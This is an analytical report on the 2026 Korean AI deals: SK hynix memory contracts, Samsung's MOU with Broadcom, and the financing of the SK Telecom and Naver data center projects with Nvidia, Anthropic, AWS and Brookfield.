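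Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. SK hynix offered 177.9 million American depositary shares, worth about $28 billion at its latest share price in Seoul, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 6 July. By the end of September it held 114.5 trillion won in cash and equivalents. It said capital spending would be significantly higher in 2027 than in 2026.

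If SK's expansion succeeds, a rough calculation shows that memory prices could average about 36 percent below their level in the third quarter of 2026 and still produce $750 billion. That average would be close to prices in the first quarter of 2026. The calculation assumes that capacity rises evenly to twice its present level over the five years, averaging 1.5 times that level, and that LTAs cover half of that capacity. At third-quarter prices, the contracts would bring in about $1.18 trillion. If the $750 billion includes data centers and SK's memory sales are only $650 billion, prices could average 45 percent below the third-quarter level.

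At 2025 prices, the same contracts would bring in only around $250 billion, or somewhat more after accounting for growth in output between 2025 and 2026. The total therefore doesn't require further price increases, but it does require memory to stay far more expensive than in 2025. How well the contracts protect SK hynix depends on their price floors, which the company has not published.

The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of wafers doubles the product. SK hynix told analysts that more plants do not automatically mean more supply. HBM uses larger chips and more complex packaging, so each wafer yields fewer bits than it would as ordinary DRAM, and finer manufacturing processes no longer increase bits per wafer as easily as they did. Fewer bits need not reduce revenue, since HBM sells for more per bit, but they would make it harder for SK hynix to deliver the volumes its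 customers want.

### Prices and supply in late 2026

SK hynix's third-quarter results, filed on 28 October, beat Korean brokerages' forecasts for sales and profit. Operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, or 80 percent of revenue. Net profit was much lower, at 39.8 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026), mostly because of losses on investments and currency movements. The results do not separate the summit's customers from others, so they don't show how much of the $750 billion has turned into sales.

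Because SK hynix has a margin of 80 percent, prices would also have to fall a long way before it had reason to stop producing. Its costs are about 20 won for every 100 won of sales. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, it would still keep about 30 won of every 50. But high margins also encourage competitors to build more capacity and customers to look for ways to use less memory.

SK hynix's average DRAM price rose more than the 13 to 18 percent TrendForce had forecast for server DRAM contracts. Part of the difference comes from the product mix, since HBM4 sells for more than the generation it replaces. NAND prices also rose, by a percentage in the mid-twenties. SK hynix planned to ship about 25 percent more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

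Ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that SK hynix was earning a better margin on it than on HBM. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the terms for 2027 reflected the higher value of HBM4 and would narrow that gap considerably. Samsung had sold all of its HBM for 2027 and was still getting requests for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. It had signed long-term agreements with 10 large customers, was negotiating with 10 more, and aimed to put 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity under them.

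SK hynix expected memory to remain scarce through 2030. It cited forecasts that the large cloud companies would increase capital spending by more than 60 percent in 2027, and it expected AI demand to more than offset falling computer and phone sales. Samsung was more cautious and said research firms expected supply to stay tight in 2028. Both companies benefit when customers believe they must sign early, so independent forecasts deserve more weight.

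Those forecasts vary more. In July, TrendForce thought server DRAM prices could keep rising through the second half of 2027, though more slowly. It expected NAND to move from a shortage of 4 to 5 percent in 2026 to a surplus in the second half of 2027. SK's NAND sales are therefore the most exposed to an early fall in prices. Morningstar was more pessimistic. In its base case, the Yongin plant and expansion by Samsung, Micron and Chinese manufacturers would erode memory makers' pricing power and could bring on a downturn.

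Solidigm, SK hynix's American SSD subsidiary, dropped its plans for a stock market listing in October because of market volatility and the fall in chip shares. SK hynix is building the shells of its new plants ahead of schedule, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, in case the shortage ends early.

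## Samsung's $200 billion: memory and chip manufacturing for Broadcom

Samsung's $200 billion comes from a single MOU with Broadcom. Samsung already sells memory on that scale, but its foundry business is far smaller, so most of the money would have to come from memory sales.

### Broadcom's custom accelerators

Nvidia sells the same GPU design to many customers, but a company that runs its own AI models at very large scale can order an accelerator designed around those models. Broadcom calls these custom chips XPUs. The customer decides what its chip has to do well, and Broadcom turns those requirements into a design that a foundry can manufacture. Broadcom also adds technology it already owns, such as the circuits that carry data between chips and connect a processor to HBM.

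Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in September that an XPU runs a customer's own models at least as well as a GPU for less than half the cost, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. On the same call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt of XPUs, while competitors had suggested about $40 billion for theirs. The two figures may cover different equipment, so the actual saving is probably smaller than the gap between them.

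Broadcom had six XPU customers at the time, and Tan described the plans of four.

| Customer | Chip | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars' worth a year for several years |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 GW in 2026, another 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | MTIA, three generations | 3 GW through 2028 |

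Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August, more than triple the figure a year earlier. Tan expected $58 billion for fiscal 2026, about $115 billion for 2027 and $230 billion for 2028.

Much of this growth depends on borrowed or invested money. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of the roughly 30 GW that Broadcom's customers want in 2027 and 2028, and neither can yet pay for that much equipment from its cash flow. In June, Broadcom set up a financing program for them with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The program started with $35 billion for 1 GW of Anthropic's computing. If investors turned down later rounds, Broadcom would need less memory from Samsung.

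Broadcom depends on other companies for the processor and the HBM in each XPU, and a shortage of either delays the finished chip. Newer designs also need more memory. Tan said the newest TPU for Google has more memory and bandwidth than the previous one, and Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, said the rising memory content of XPUs was reducing Broadcom's gross margin. That suggests Broadcom buys at least some of the memory itself and resells it as part of the chip at a lower markup than it earns on its own designs.

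### The three parts of the MOU

The memory part covers HBM and other products for Broadcom's next-generation accelerators. In its release, Samsung says only that the companies "plan to pursue" cooperation on supply, and it gives no volume or price.

In foundry work, the MOU covers Samsung's processes at 2 nanometers and below. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same work. The release names only one type of Broadcom product for these processes, "Wireless Broadband Communications (WBC) solutions", which Yang described as communications chips for high-speed data transfer.

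Nam and Lee went further, reporting that Samsung would provide manufacturing services for Broadcom's AI accelerators. Samsung's release links accelerators only to the memory part of the deal, although it says packaging should eventually lead to better "AI and networking silicon". Samsung would clearly like to make XPUs, but the MOU does not name any that it will make.

Advanced packaging is the most tentative part, since the companies only expect their cooperation to "extend" to it. In 2.5D packaging, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon called an interposer, whose fine wiring connects them. 2.3D packaging generally means a similar arrangement with an organic interposer, which is usually cheaper but can't carry wiring as fine. Samsung describes both as built on its 2-nanometer process, so much of the packaging business probably depends on Samsung first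 winning the contract to make the processor.

Some reports, including *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026), treated all this as a firm order. But TrendForce said the final amount would depend on how much Broadcom buys, what price it pays, and whether the products pass qualification and reach mass production.

### Samsung's position in HBM4 and HBM4E

Samsung is well placed to supply the memory. It began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, which Nam and Lee described as an industry first, and sent customers the first HBM4E samples in May. By the third quarter, HBM4 made up 60 percent of its HBM revenue, and HBM4 sales had more than tripled from the previous quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half.

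Samsung also said it had reached its goal of matching its overall DRAM market share in HBM. Counterpoint had estimated that it was slightly short of that in the second quarter.

Custom accelerators may suit Samsung particularly well. The base die of an HBM4 stack is a logic chip, which a memory maker can adapt to one customer's processor. Samsung makes this die in its own foundry on a 4-nanometer process, so it can change both the die and the memory above it without involving another manufacturer. The memory and manufacturing halves of the MOU therefore overlap, because Samsung's foundry makes part of every HBM4 stack that Broadcom buys from the company.

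Samsung told analysts that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, use larger chips and need more steps to lay down metal wiring, which limits how much of this memory the industry can make. Broadcom would be asking for more memory per accelerator just as each wafer yields fewer chips.

### The 2-nanometer process and its customers

Samsung's foundry has been winning orders, though from a weak starting point. It had its best quarter ever for new orders in the third quarter of 2025, thanks to large 2-nanometer orders, according to Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* (2025). Samsung expected to have more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025, counting small and large chips equally.

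Tesla, the best-known outside customer, signed a $16.5 billion contract for logic chips in 2025, according to Yang. That is about a twelfth of the Broadcom figure. AMD may become a customer too. In March 2026 it signed an MOU with Samsung for HBM4 and server DRAM and agreed to discuss a foundry partnership, according to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026). Jun Young-hyun, who heads Samsung's chip division, said in June that he had also discussed foundry work with Jensen Huang. These talks suggest that Samsung is using scarce memory to start conversations about its foundry. The AMD and Broadcom MOUs are both more definite about memory than about making processors.

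A foundry's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, largely determines whether such talks lead to orders. If a hypothetical wafer costs $20,000 and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $500 at a 40 percent yield and $250 at 80 percent. A low yield also limits how many chips the foundry can deliver, which matters even more than cost to a customer who is short of them.

Samsung told analysts in October that its 4-nanometer base die for HBM4 had achieved the highest yield in its foundry's history. 권's account of the call includes no yield for 2 nanometers. A base die is much simpler than an accelerator, so its yield is a poor guide to how well Samsung could make an XPU. S&P Global (2026) reported that production of phone chips on the second generation of the 2-nanometer process was due in the second half of 2026. That should be better evidence, but large chips usually have lower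 yields than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect.

Capacity is another limit, as Samsung expected demand for its processes at 8 nanometers and below to exceed what its plants can make. Samsung has begun running the clean room and bringing in equipment at its first plant in Taylor, Texas. It was considering more plants but did not announce where or when it would build them.

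### Comparing $40 billion a year with Samsung's revenue

Over five years, $200 billion is $40 billion a year, or about 53 trillion won at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The presidential office's figure of 290 trillion won is higher, at 58 trillion a year, because the won was weaker in July.

The yearly rate in the table is quarterly revenue multiplied by four. The 2025 figure comes from TelecomLead's *Samsung Electronics Q3 2025 Revenue Rises 15%*.

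| Business | Quarterly revenue (trillion won) | Yearly rate (trillion won) | 53 trillion won as a share of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip division, third quarter of 2025 | 33.1 | 132 | 40% |
| Chip division, third quarter of 2026 | 147.1 | 588 | 9% |
| Memory only, third quarter of 2026 | 140.7 | 563 | 9% |
| Foundry and System LSI together, third quarter of 2026 | 6.4 | 26 | About 210% |

The last row is the chip division's total minus memory. It includes System LSI, the unit that designs Samsung's own phone processors, so the foundry's sales to outside customers are smaller than this figure. Securities analysts estimated that System LSI and the foundry were both still losing money, according to 권. The figure may also leave out some work the foundry does for other parts of Samsung, such as HBM base dies.

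Samsung published no split between memory and foundry work, but these figures narrow the possibilities. If a tenth of the money, $4 billion a year, went to foundry work and packaging, the combined revenue of the foundry and System LSI would rise by about a fifth. A quarter of the money would raise it by about half, and half would more than double it. The whole $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of Samsung's current memory sales.

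Foundry work can therefore make up a large share of the $200 billion only if Samsung expands that business very quickly. Even 10 to 25 percent, or $20 billion to $50 billion over the five years, would be an enormous success. The top of that range is three times the size of the Tesla contract.

The comparison with memory depends on current prices. The chip division's revenue more than quadrupled in a year during a severe shortage. If prices fell back toward their 2025 level, either $40 billion would again be a large part of Samsung's chip sales, or the same quantity of chips would bring in much less than $40 billion.

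### Whether Broadcom will spend that much

Paying Samsung $40 billion a year would take almost one and a half times what Broadcom now spends on making all its chips. Thuener put the gross margin of Broadcom's chip business at about 67 percent in the August quarter, so $20.8 billion worth of chips cost about $6.9 billion to produce. At that rate, Broadcom spends about $27 billion a year on wafers, memory, packaging and everything else, from all its suppliers.

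Broadcom's production costs should grow quickly, however. If its margin and its sales of other chips stay the same, Tan's revenue forecasts imply costs of about $44 billion in fiscal 2027 and $82 billion in fiscal 2028. If revenue then stayed level through 2030, Broadcom would spend about $290 billion over the four years. Samsung would need almost 70 percent of that to reach $200 billion, which looks too high for a company that is not Broadcom's main foundry.

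The $200 billion would be easier to reach if Broadcom's margin were lower. If more expensive memory reduced the margin to 50 percent, Broadcom's costs over four years would come to about $440 billion, and Samsung would need 46 percent of them. So the estimate seems to depend on Broadcom continuing to grow strongly after 2028, memory taking up a much larger part of its costs, or both. Alternatively, the companies may have included memory that Broadcom's customers would buy themselves for chips Broadcom designs. Samsung did not explain the estimate in its release.

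The same arithmetic limits how much the one named foundry product could contribute. Broadcom counts wireless and broadband among its non-AI businesses, whose chips together brought in $4.2 billion in the August quarter. At the chip business's average margin, those chips cost about $5.5 billion a year to make. Even if Samsung made all of them, it would take in less than $30 billion over five years, and most of them don't need a 2-nanometer process. The foundry part could be much larger only if Samsung made accelerators or AI networking chips.

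### What would have to move from TSMC

Broadcom's main manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. Accelerators made by TSMC can use Samsung's HBM once the memory has passed qualification, so Broadcom could buy a lot of memory from Samsung without moving any processor production away from TSMC.

Moving a processor to another foundry is much harder. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and Samsung's 2-nanometer process has different transistors and layout rules from TSMC's. To switch, Broadcom would have to redo the physical design, make and test trial chips, and win the customer's approval again. Tan told analysts that Broadcom delivers TPUs faster than anyone else and without having to correct the first design. Changing foundries would put that record at risk for customers who care a lot about time.

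Most accelerators for the next two years are also too far along to change. Broadcom was already shipping Google's newest TPU and the first version of Jalapeño in September. OpenAI's next chip was close to tape-out, when the finished design goes to a foundry, and Broadcom was developing the TPUs that Google will need in 2028 and 2029. Tan also said Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet its 2027 and 2028 forecasts. An XPU from Samsung's foundry therefore looks more likely in 2029 or 2030, near the end of the MOU. But Tan did not name the foundry for any of the designs in progress, and the XPU could come sooner if Broadcom has already chosen Samsung for one of them.

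Broadcom could start with less risky products, such as wireless chips. They are smaller than accelerators, and a delay would not leave a data center without processors. If Samsung made them well, Broadcom could give it networking chips next, and then perhaps a whole XPU. The products in Samsung's release fit that order.

The strongest reason for Broadcom to add a second foundry is a shortage of supply. Tan said demand for 2027 was above the $115 billion forecast and that Broadcom would try to obtain more supply. "We can ship significantly more," he told analysts, though he also worried that data centers might not be ready for the chips in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). A second foundry would help if a lack of advanced wafers were limiting Broadcom's shipments. But Samsung's advanced lines are full, so extra volume would probably have to wait for the Taylor plant or a later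 one.

The packaging would have to move with the processor. TSMC packages accelerators with its own 2.5D technology, and a customer who buys both manufacturing and packaging from TSMC avoids shipping valuable unfinished parts between companies. Broadcom is also addressing one packaging shortage itself by making substrates, the small boards beneath a chip package, at its plant in Singapore, where production will start in fiscal 2027.

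### Developments since July

The MOU has had little visible follow-up. Tan and Thuener spoke at length about supply in their prepared remarks in September but did not mention Samsung. 권's account of Samsung's October call includes no contract with Broadcom. Samsung did not name the 10 large customers with long-term memory agreements, so Broadcom may be among them. Samsung said the customers for such agreements now include mobile, car and network equipment companies as well as data center operators.

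Samsung's HBM for 2027 is sold out, so any HBM Broadcom buys that year should already be part of the agreed volume, and large additional purchases would have to wait until 2028. A late start would leave fewer years to spend the $200 billion. For example, if Broadcom spent $20 billion with Samsung by the end of 2027, it would need to spend $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), from a Hungarian hardware site, links to two October headlines relevant to Samsung's side of the plan. One is about Nvidia qualifying Samsung's HBM4E, and the other is about Anthropic and a 2-nanometer chip from Samsung. Neither mentions Broadcom, and headlines are weak evidence. The second would matter, if correct, because Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and 2028. The chip could be the first large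 foundry project under the MOU if Broadcom designed it. If Anthropic went to Samsung directly, the foundry would gain an important customer, but the revenue would not count toward Broadcom's $200 billion.

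## The AI data centers: SK Telecom, Naver and their partners

SK Telecom and Naver lead the data center projects, totaling about 5 GW, that Kim Yong-beom announced in San Francisco. Their foreign partners would supply processors, invest or use the computing power. By December 2026, Naver had a signed financing contract, Nvidia's investment and a first customer. SK Telecom's projects are much larger and less settled.

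| Project | Who builds and runs it | Who pays | Who uses it | When it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia, up to 2 GW | SK Telecom | SK Telecom, with partners and lenders still to be found | Companies in Korea and the wider Asia-Pacific region | First site in 2027 |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic, about 1 GW | SK Telecom, with Anthropic's role still open | Not settled | Probably Anthropic | No date |
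| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services, Ulsan and other sites | SK Telecom and its subsidiary SK Broadband | SK and Amazon, which pledged $4 billion for Ulsan | Amazon's cloud business | Ulsan from late 2027 |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield, 0.2 GW at first | Naver and its subsidiary Naver Cloud | Brookfield up to $9 billion, Nvidia $1 billion, Naver the rest | AI companies, other businesses and government | First half of 2027 |

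### SK Telecom and Nvidia

In June, Nvidia and SK Telecom described this project only as "gigawatt-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). The July letters of intent capped it at 2 GW and kept 2027 as the date for the first site. SK Telecom will run the data centers and sell computing power to other companies. Nvidia will supply its Vera Rubin systems and DSX, a standard design for the hardware, software and operation of an AI factory.

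Kim told reporters that Nvidia would also give SK Telecom priority access to Vera Rubin systems, according to The Korea Herald. Scarce memory limits how many of these systems Nvidia can build, so priority could be valuable. But the published terms include no quantity or delivery schedule, and Nvidia may have made similar promises to other customers.

The two companies did not name a customer in July. In its own plan for a much larger buildout, SK Telecom (2026) listed "key anchor tenants" among the things it still had to secure. An anchor tenant is a large customer that agrees to rent much of a data center before it opens. Banks lend more readily against such a contract than against a forecast of demand.

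The announcements also omit the location and size of the 2027 site. SK Telecom expects its main 5 GW program to start opening only in 2029, so the 2027 site is probably small or in a building SK already has.

### SK Telecom and Anthropic

SK Telecom and Anthropic agreed to pursue a data center of about 1 GW in Korea. *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026) calls their document an MOU in the text but a letter of intent in a news agency photo caption. The reports of the signing give no site, cost or opening date.

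The science ministry calls this project "investment and cooperation", which could mean that Anthropic would put its own money into the building and equipment. It could also mean that Anthropic would sign a long lease and SK Telecom would borrow against the expected rent. The lease looks more likely, because Anthropic's cash flow can't yet cover all the computing equipment it wants through Broadcom.

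SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, told reporters in June that the company was an early investor in Anthropic and had joined its Series H funding round, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*. SK Telecom therefore owns a small stake in a company that may become its largest data center customer.

Kim said the project could grow to 2 or even 3 GW, but this was Kim's impression of a private meeting between Dario Amodei and President Lee, and Kim had good reason to describe it optimistically. Anthropic does want computing power on that scale, though. Broadcom expects Anthropic to need 16 GW of Google's TPUs between 2026 and 2028, so 1 GW in Korea would be a modest addition.

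### SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services

SK and Amazon were already building a data center in Ulsan when the summit took place. SK Telecom and SK Broadband bought the land from another SK company for 28.3 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan*. They planned to open about 40 MW by November 2027 and the full 103 MW by February 2029. The Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap* gives nearly the same schedule, with 60,000 GPUs by 2029, and says SK wants to buy neighboring land and eventually expand to 1 GW.

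At the groundbreaking ceremony for the Ulsan AI data center, SK Telecom signed an MOU with the city that included expanding the center to a gigawatt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*. SK Telecom and Amazon extended their partnership beyond Ulsan in July 2026 but did not name the other sites.

In June 2025 Amazon pledged $4 billion for Ulsan. In late October Matt Garman, who heads Amazon Web Services, told President Lee that the company would also build data centers in Incheon and Gyeonggi Province, near Seoul. Smart City Korea's *President Lee meets with AWS CEO Matt Garman*, a translated government notice, lists this second investment as more than $50 billion by 2031. That must be a mistake for $5 billion, because the notice's headline gives 7 trillion won, a little under $5 billion, and its text gives a total of only $9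 billion for Amazon and six other foreign companies.

Amazon has pledged about $9 billion, including Ulsan, which would pay for less than 0.2 GW at SK Telecom's estimate of data center costs. A gigawatt with Amazon would therefore need far more money than Amazon pledged in 2025. It is unclear whether SK has any part in the Incheon and Gyeonggi sites.

### Nvidia's $1 billion stake in Naver

In June, Naver announced a 55 MW AI factory at its existing data center in Sejong, south of Seoul. The July plan expands it to 200 MW by 2028. Nvidia would spend its $1 billion on new shares in Naver itself, but only if Naver first secured other financing.

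Under the July terms, Naver would issue Nvidia about 7.24 million shares at 204,500 won each, according to *Nvidia takes 4.5% stake in Naver with $1 bil. strategic investment* (Lee, 2026). Nvidia would then own 4.5 percent of the company, with payment due on 30 October. The sale would be Naver's first to a chosen investor in 22 years. Naver planned to cancel 4.9 million of the shares it held itself to limit the dilution of existing shareholders.

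Naver met Nvidia's condition on 27 October by signing with Brookfield. It then set 6 November as the payment date, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia to make $1 bil. investment in Naver next week* (2026). The number of shares would depend on the exchange rate on 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *Naver Sets Nov. 3 Share Count for Nvidia's Planned $1 Billion Investment* (2026).

The investment closed on 6 November. Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won for 6,558,435 shares, or about 4.13 percent of Naver, according to *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로* (정, 2026). Nvidia became Naver's third-largest shareholder, behind the National Pension Service and the American asset manager BlackRock.

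Nvidia got about 9 percent fewer shares than in the July plan because the won had strengthened. The deal fixed Nvidia's payment in dollars and the share price in won. The July share count implies that $1 billion was worth about 1.48 trillion won, compared with 1.34 trillion in November. Naver gave up a smaller stake and received fewer won, but the drop in won matters less because Naver will buy most of its GPUs at dollar prices.

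### How Brookfield's $9 billion works

Brookfield's money does not go to Naver. 김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*, described the arrangement, which works like this:

1. Brookfield sets up a company, provisionally called Asset Co., and provides all of its capital.
2. Asset Co. spends up to $9 billion on GPUs and data centers.
3. Naver Cloud buys computing power from Asset Co. and sells it to customers.
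4. Naver Cloud pays Asset Co. a usage fee linked to its revenue from the business.
5. Naver, the parent company, guarantees these payments.

Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion* adds that the capital comes from Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Fund. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, so a good part of Brookfield's money will go to Nvidia, probably far more than the $1 billion Nvidia paid for its shares.

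This spares Naver the upfront cost of buying the equipment but leaves it with much of the risk. The guarantee runs to the end of 2034 and covers an estimated 18.74 trillion won, about 65 percent of Naver's equity and more than one and a half times its 2025 sales. Naver also has to include Asset Co. in its group accounts because accounting rules treat it as controlling the company, even though it owns none of it. Naver said the guarantee was meant to build trust and involved no actual spending, but Naver would have to pay if Naver Cloud could not.

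Each batch of equipment carries its own six-year payment obligation, according to 전 (2026), in *최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다*. The guarantee also covers damages and penalties that Naver Cloud might owe under the contracts, but Naver left these out of the 18.74 trillion won because it could not estimate them. Naver Cloud will pay its parent about 671 billion won for the guarantee if Brookfield invests the full amount.

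Asset Co. would receive about 55 percent more than it invests, since $9 billion is about 12 trillion won. If it received the money in six equal yearly payments, had no running costs and its equipment ended up worthless, the return would be about 14 percent a year. The actual return depends on who pays for electricity and maintenance, and on what six-year-old GPUs will be worth.

### Naver's first customer

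On 12 November Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, announced the first contract for the AI factory. An American AI company will use about 20 MW, a tenth of the planned 200 MW and more than a third of the first 55 MW, supplied with Nvidia's B300 GPUs and Vera Rubin systems. Naver expects about 2 trillion won of revenue over the life of the contract. It forecast that the AI factory business would earn its first revenue in the first half of 2027 and make an operating profit that year.

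The customer has committed to only four or five years, depending on the chip, while Naver Cloud's obligation for the same equipment lasts six years. 전 pointed out that Naver didn't say in its filing on the guarantee whether Naver Cloud would owe a minimum fee if the equipment stood idle.

A rough calculation shows how much this gap could matter. If Brookfield's $9 billion pays for the whole 200 MW, then 20 MW accounts for a tenth of the guaranteed payments, or about 1.87 trillion won over six years. That is 312 billion won a year, while the customer would bring in 400 to 500 billion.

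Naver Cloud would therefore have about 90 to 190 billion won a year left for electricity, staff and profit while the contract runs. If the customer left at the end and nobody replaced it, the remaining payments could use up nearly all of that money, because over six years Naver Cloud would take in 2 trillion won and owe 1.87 trillion before running costs. A fee that fell to zero when revenue did would protect Naver from this, but Brookfield would then have little use for a six-year guarantee.

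Renting the same machines to someone else may also bring in less. By 2031 or 2032 customers will be able to choose newer GPUs that do more work for the same electricity, so Naver would probably have to cut its price. But Naver plans to order equipment only after confirming demand, which limits its potential losses. 유 (2026), in *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다*, similarly found that the structure reduces the initial burden but will pay off in the long run only with outside customers.

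### Adding up the gigawatts

The named projects reach 5 GW only if each one grows to its full intended size. The table lists "gigawatt-scale" projects as 1 GW, and its last column includes only capacity for which the companies have published a size and a date.

| Project | Full ambition | Size and date published |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | 2 GW | None (the first site has a date but no size) |
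| SK Telecom and Anthropic | 1 GW | None |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services | 1 GW | 0.1 GW by February 2029 |
| Naver | 1 GW | 0.2 GW by 2028 |
| Total | 5 GW | 0.3 GW |

So about 6 percent of the 5 GW has both a size and a date. Some of the total may also be outside Korea. 정 reported that Naver's gigawatt would be spread over sites in Korea and abroad, with Sejong as the base.

The match with 5 GW could be a coincidence, because SK Telecom alone had a plan of that size. 서 noted that in June SK had announced 5 GW by 2029 as part of the three megaprojects. SK Telecom's own release in early July gave a slower schedule, with the 5 GW opening in stages from 2029. If Kim's figure was SK Telecom's plan alone, Naver's capacity would bring the total to as much as 6 GW.

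SK Telecom's regional breakdown is also incomplete. It plans more than 2 GW in the southeast, around Ulsan, and 1 GW in the southwest, which makes a little over 3 GW. The company did not say where the rest of its planned capacity would go.

The summit did not create 5 GW of new plans. The Nvidia project dates from June, the Ulsan data center from 2025, and SK Telecom set its 5 GW target before it announced a data center with Anthropic. In July, the companies mainly added partners, along with 145 MW at Naver and a higher upper limit for the Nvidia project.

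### Whether 5 GW means 2 million GPUs

The Korean officials' estimate of 2 million B200 GPUs works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt by itself, so the other 1.5 kilowatts would have to cover cooling, power supply losses and the GPU's share of the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment. That is somewhat high but reasonable for a rough estimate.

The companies' figures imply less power per GPU. NVIDIA's estimate for Naver's Vera Rubin GPUs works out to 2 kilowatts each, and SK's 60,000 GPUs in Ulsan would have about 1.7 kilowatts each. At those rates, 5 GW would power 2.5 to 3 million GPUs.

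These differences shouldn't be taken too seriously. Newer GPUs usually draw more power than older ones, so it is odd that the figure for Naver's is lower than the B200's. The companies may be measuring different things, since a company can count all the electricity a site can draw or only the part that reaches the computers.

The 2 million figure describes the size of the data centers, and Nvidia should not expect to sell them that many GPUs. Anthropic uses large numbers of Google's TPUs and Amazon designs its own AI accelerators, so some of the capacity may use no Nvidia GPUs. The rest would mostly hold systems newer than the B200. Each of these does more work, and if each also draws more power, the same amount of electricity would run fewer of them.

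In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply about 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, which would need 0.5 to 0.65 GW at 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each. The figure of 2 million GPUs is almost eight times as high. Adding the two figures could count some GPUs twice, because SK and Naver could install some of those promised in 2025 in the data centers announced in 2026.

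### What 5 GW would cost

SK Telecom estimated that a data center of 1 GW could cost about 70 trillion won, which makes 350 trillion won for 5 GW. The amount in dollars depends heavily on the exchange rate:

- w.media's *SK Telecom plans 15 GW AI data center expansion across South Korea* (2026) converted the 70 trillion won to $45.6 billion, which makes $228 billion for 5 GW.
- At the presidential office's rate in July, 5 GW would cost about $242 billion.
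- At the rate Nvidia paid in November, it would cost about $261 billion.

The earlier estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, based on Naver's plan, gives a similar result of $250 billion. That estimate could be too low, because Nvidia said in July that Naver would fund whatever the project needed beyond what Brookfield and Nvidia provide. The figure for Ulsan is lower, at about $39 billion per gigawatt, only because it counts Amazon's $4 billion and leaves out whatever SK spends.

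A fair estimate is therefore $230 billion to $260 billion. SK Telecom gave rising memory prices as one reason for the high cost. Those same prices have made SK hynix, another SK Group company, highly profitable.

### Where SK Telecom might find the money

SK Telecom plans to fund the data centers from four sources: its own investment, investment by strategic partners, long-term contracts with customers, and project financing, in which lenders rely on the income of a particular data center instead of the whole company. It will adjust its spending to demand and financing conditions as it expands toward 15 GW by 2035, according to The Korea Times, so it can easily slow the expansion.

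SK Telecom has so far committed little compared with 350 trillion won. In July it set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to find sites and customers and to build substations and power lines. Its board approved 750 billion won for SK Hyper through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. That is about 1 percent of the cost of one gigawatt, enough to prepare sites but not to fill them with GPUs.

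Another company, SK Horizon, will take over SK Broadband's existing data center and undersea cable business. 박 (2026), in *막대한 AI 인프라 투자 규모…GSMA가 SKT 주목한 이유*, reported that SK Telecom would keep 51 percent. The American investment firm KKR and a consortium of two Korean firms, IMM Investment and Stonebridge Capital, would take the other 49 percent. SK Telecom aimed to complete the split in the first quarter of 2027. An August headline in the same outlet, ZDNet Korea, put the outside investment at more than 3 trillion won, which is less than a twentieth of the cost of 1 GW.

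Tim Hatt of GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, praised the structure because SK Telecom keeps formal control while others help pay for construction. Phone companies have long raised money for towers and cables in similar ways. But a tower can earn rent for decades, while GPUs lose value within a few years, so investors in AI data centers need to recover their money much sooner. GSMA Intelligence estimates that AI factories could add up to 5 percent to what operators can earn from their present cloud services.

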